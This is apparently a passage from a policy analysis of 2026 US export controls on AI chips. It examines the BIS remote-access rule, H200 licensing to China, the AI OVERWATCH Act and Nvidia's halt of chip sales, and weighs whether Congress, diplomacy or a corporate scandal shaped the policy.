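The administration tightened one part of its export policy in November. BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. A data center could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where BIS would not have let anyone ship those chips, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

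The new rule leaves most of that opinion in place and restricts shipments of chips to the data centers instead. It requires a license when the shipper knows that a center will supply companies from China, or another place the rule covers, with a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For B200s, the limit works out at:

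12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

For H200s, the limit is about 758. These are small numbers for an AI company. If River Cloud, the hypothetical Chinese company, rented 10,000 B200s in Singapore, it would be at thirty times the limit.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites that share work. If River Cloud rented 200 B200s in each of two linked data centers, each site would score 7.2 million, but BIS would count them together, for a total of 14.4 million. The license requirement also applies if the chips' use changes later. An operator that bought chips to serve a local bank would need a license before giving River Cloud more than the limit.

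Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions".

BIS released the text in mid-November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice.

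Officials did not publicly link the rule to Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang or to any pending bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A journalist, Dille (2026), called the rule the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

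The scandal may have affected when the rule came out, but it probably did not prompt officials to start writing it. The rule is 132 pages long and covers matters unrelated to Megaspeed, such as how chip factories should check their customers. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chips worldwide that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. Officials could hardly have prepared all of that in the few days after Huang resigned. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published before the release, noted that the move could help the department answer its critics, which would have been a good reason to finish quickly.

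In its announcement, BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual line that points to a dispute within the administration. On November 13, Bessent had complained on CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the U.S. Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). BIS published its rule within days. Distrust of Lutnick among his own colleagues explains the rule at least as well as pressure from Congress does.

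If a bill did contribute to the remote access rule, it was most likely the Remote Access Security Act, which dealt with the same loophole. The rule may even have helped opponents of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Bessent cited it on November 20 while arguing that older chips needed no further restrictions. An administration that wanted to avoid a law would have reason to act first and then say the problem was solved. That would count as influence from Congress, but no official has described the decision that way.

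### Licensing before and after the votes

Until November, licenses and shipments mostly rose as the bill advanced. If the bill had restrained the administration, at least one of them should have fallen.

| Period | Progress of the bill | H200-class chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2025 to January 20, 2026 | Mast introduces the bill | Nvidia applies to supply Tencent; BIS opens the way to case-by-case licenses |
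| January 21 to July 13 | The House committee approves it 42–2; Banks introduces a Senate version | Approvals reach 879,868 by May 11, with no deliveries as of May |
| July 14 to November 11 | Banks announces its inclusion in the Senate's defense bill | Shipments grow from "very few" to $2.4 billion in a quarter |
| November 12 to December 8 | House and Senate leaders agree to include it | Nvidia stops shipping |

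The public totals do not separate approvals made before the January vote from those made after it. Most probably came afterward, because BIS began case-by-case review only about a week before the markup and Nvidia described a process lasting more than half a year. BIS thus continued to license H200s after the committee had voted overwhelmingly for a bill that would cancel all of those licenses.

The BIS summary stops in May, so there is no comparable record for the period after July 14. Nvidia's revenue shows that the administration let companies use their licenses while the bill was pending in the defense package, but not whether BIS granted new licenses or denied any applications.

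The total that BIS approved offers a further clue. It is almost the same as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's figure of about 890,000 chips for the January rule's volume cap:

879,868 ÷ 890,000 ≈ 0.99

The match suggests that BIS approved nearly as many chips as its own rule allowed, though it could be a coincidence, because nobody outside the government knows exactly how BIS applies the cap. If so, companies got only a quarter of what they asked for mainly because of the cap, not the bill. If BIS had been holding back to please Congress, it would more likely have stopped well below the limit.

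The bill may have restrained the administration, since officials might have dropped the cap or sold stronger chips if Congress had not been watching. This is hard to test. The strongest evidence would be a Blackwell sale to China that the administration considered and then dropped, because the bill's ban was aimed at Blackwell chips. Neither BIS nor Bessent described such a sale, and the license records cover only H200-class chips. The administration had also left Blackwell out when it first decided to allow H200 sales, before Mast introduced the bill.

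Officials pointed to things other than the bill when they explained their policy. Commerce said its approach to the H200 was "based on a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026", and a BIS spokesperson added that several agencies took part in the decisions. Bessent cited the president's wishes, saying Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive Nvidia chips above the H100. Taken literally, that contradicts Trump's approval of the H200, a later chip. But the two chips have the same processing performance and differ mainly in memory, so Bessent may have meant that China should get nothing beyond that level of performance.

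Officials seldom admit that Congress forced them to act, so the bill could have affected export policy even though they have not said so. Without such a statement, the case for an effect depends on timing, which does not support it well.

### Diplomacy, Beijing and the scandal

Trade diplomacy explains the opening of H200 sales better than anything Congress did. Trump decided to allow the sales after a 2025 summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. Reuters called the result a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing. The agreement stayed in place after the House committee's vote in January and the Senate announcement in July, and Nvidia was still selling under it in the quarter when Xi visited Washington. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing had reason to keep the agreement, whatever Congress was debating.

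Beijing's import policy explains the low chip deliveries of early 2026 better than diplomacy does, since both presidents had apparently accepted the sales in principle. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases, which limits how much credit anyone in Washington can claim for the low deliveries. Someone unaware of this might have mistaken them for successful American restraint.

Nvidia's November halt in AI chip sales to China is the change the bill could most plausibly have influenced. Every known version up to then would have canceled existing licenses, so a cautious company might have stopped taking orders it wasn't sure it could fill. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That remark could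 cover pending legislation.

It could also refer to the scandal, and the dates make that reading more likely. Banks had announced the bill's inclusion in July, and Nvidia kept shipping for months. The company disclosed the halt five days after its chief executive resigned over his ties to a suspected spy, when further sales to China would have been embarrassing whether or not a law was coming. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the scandal also made the bill more likely to pass.

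The Korea Times reported before the November rule came out that Chinese companies were looking for computing capacity to rent abroad. This is a clearer sign of acting in anticipation, but it is weak evidence that the AI OVERWATCH Act changed their plans, because the companies feared limits on remote access, which the bill largely left to other measures.

### What the bill took from the January rule

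The BIS rule also influenced the bill. About a week after BIS acted, Mast's committee approved a version that used the rule's threshold of 21,000. w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reported, from the committee's announcement, that the bill would also write Commerce Department security provisions into law.

The 50% cap in the December text apparently also comes from the rule. By then, supporters could see from Mast's records that the administration had approved sales up to roughly that level, and they had reason to worry that a later decision would raise it.

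Congress may also have influenced the rule's design. Banks's office said that BIS drew on his GAIN AI Act, which Congress failed to pass in 2025. If so, that bill had more influence on the 2026 H200 licenses than the AI OVERWATCH Act did. However, Banks had an interest in making this claim, and BIS has not confirmed it.
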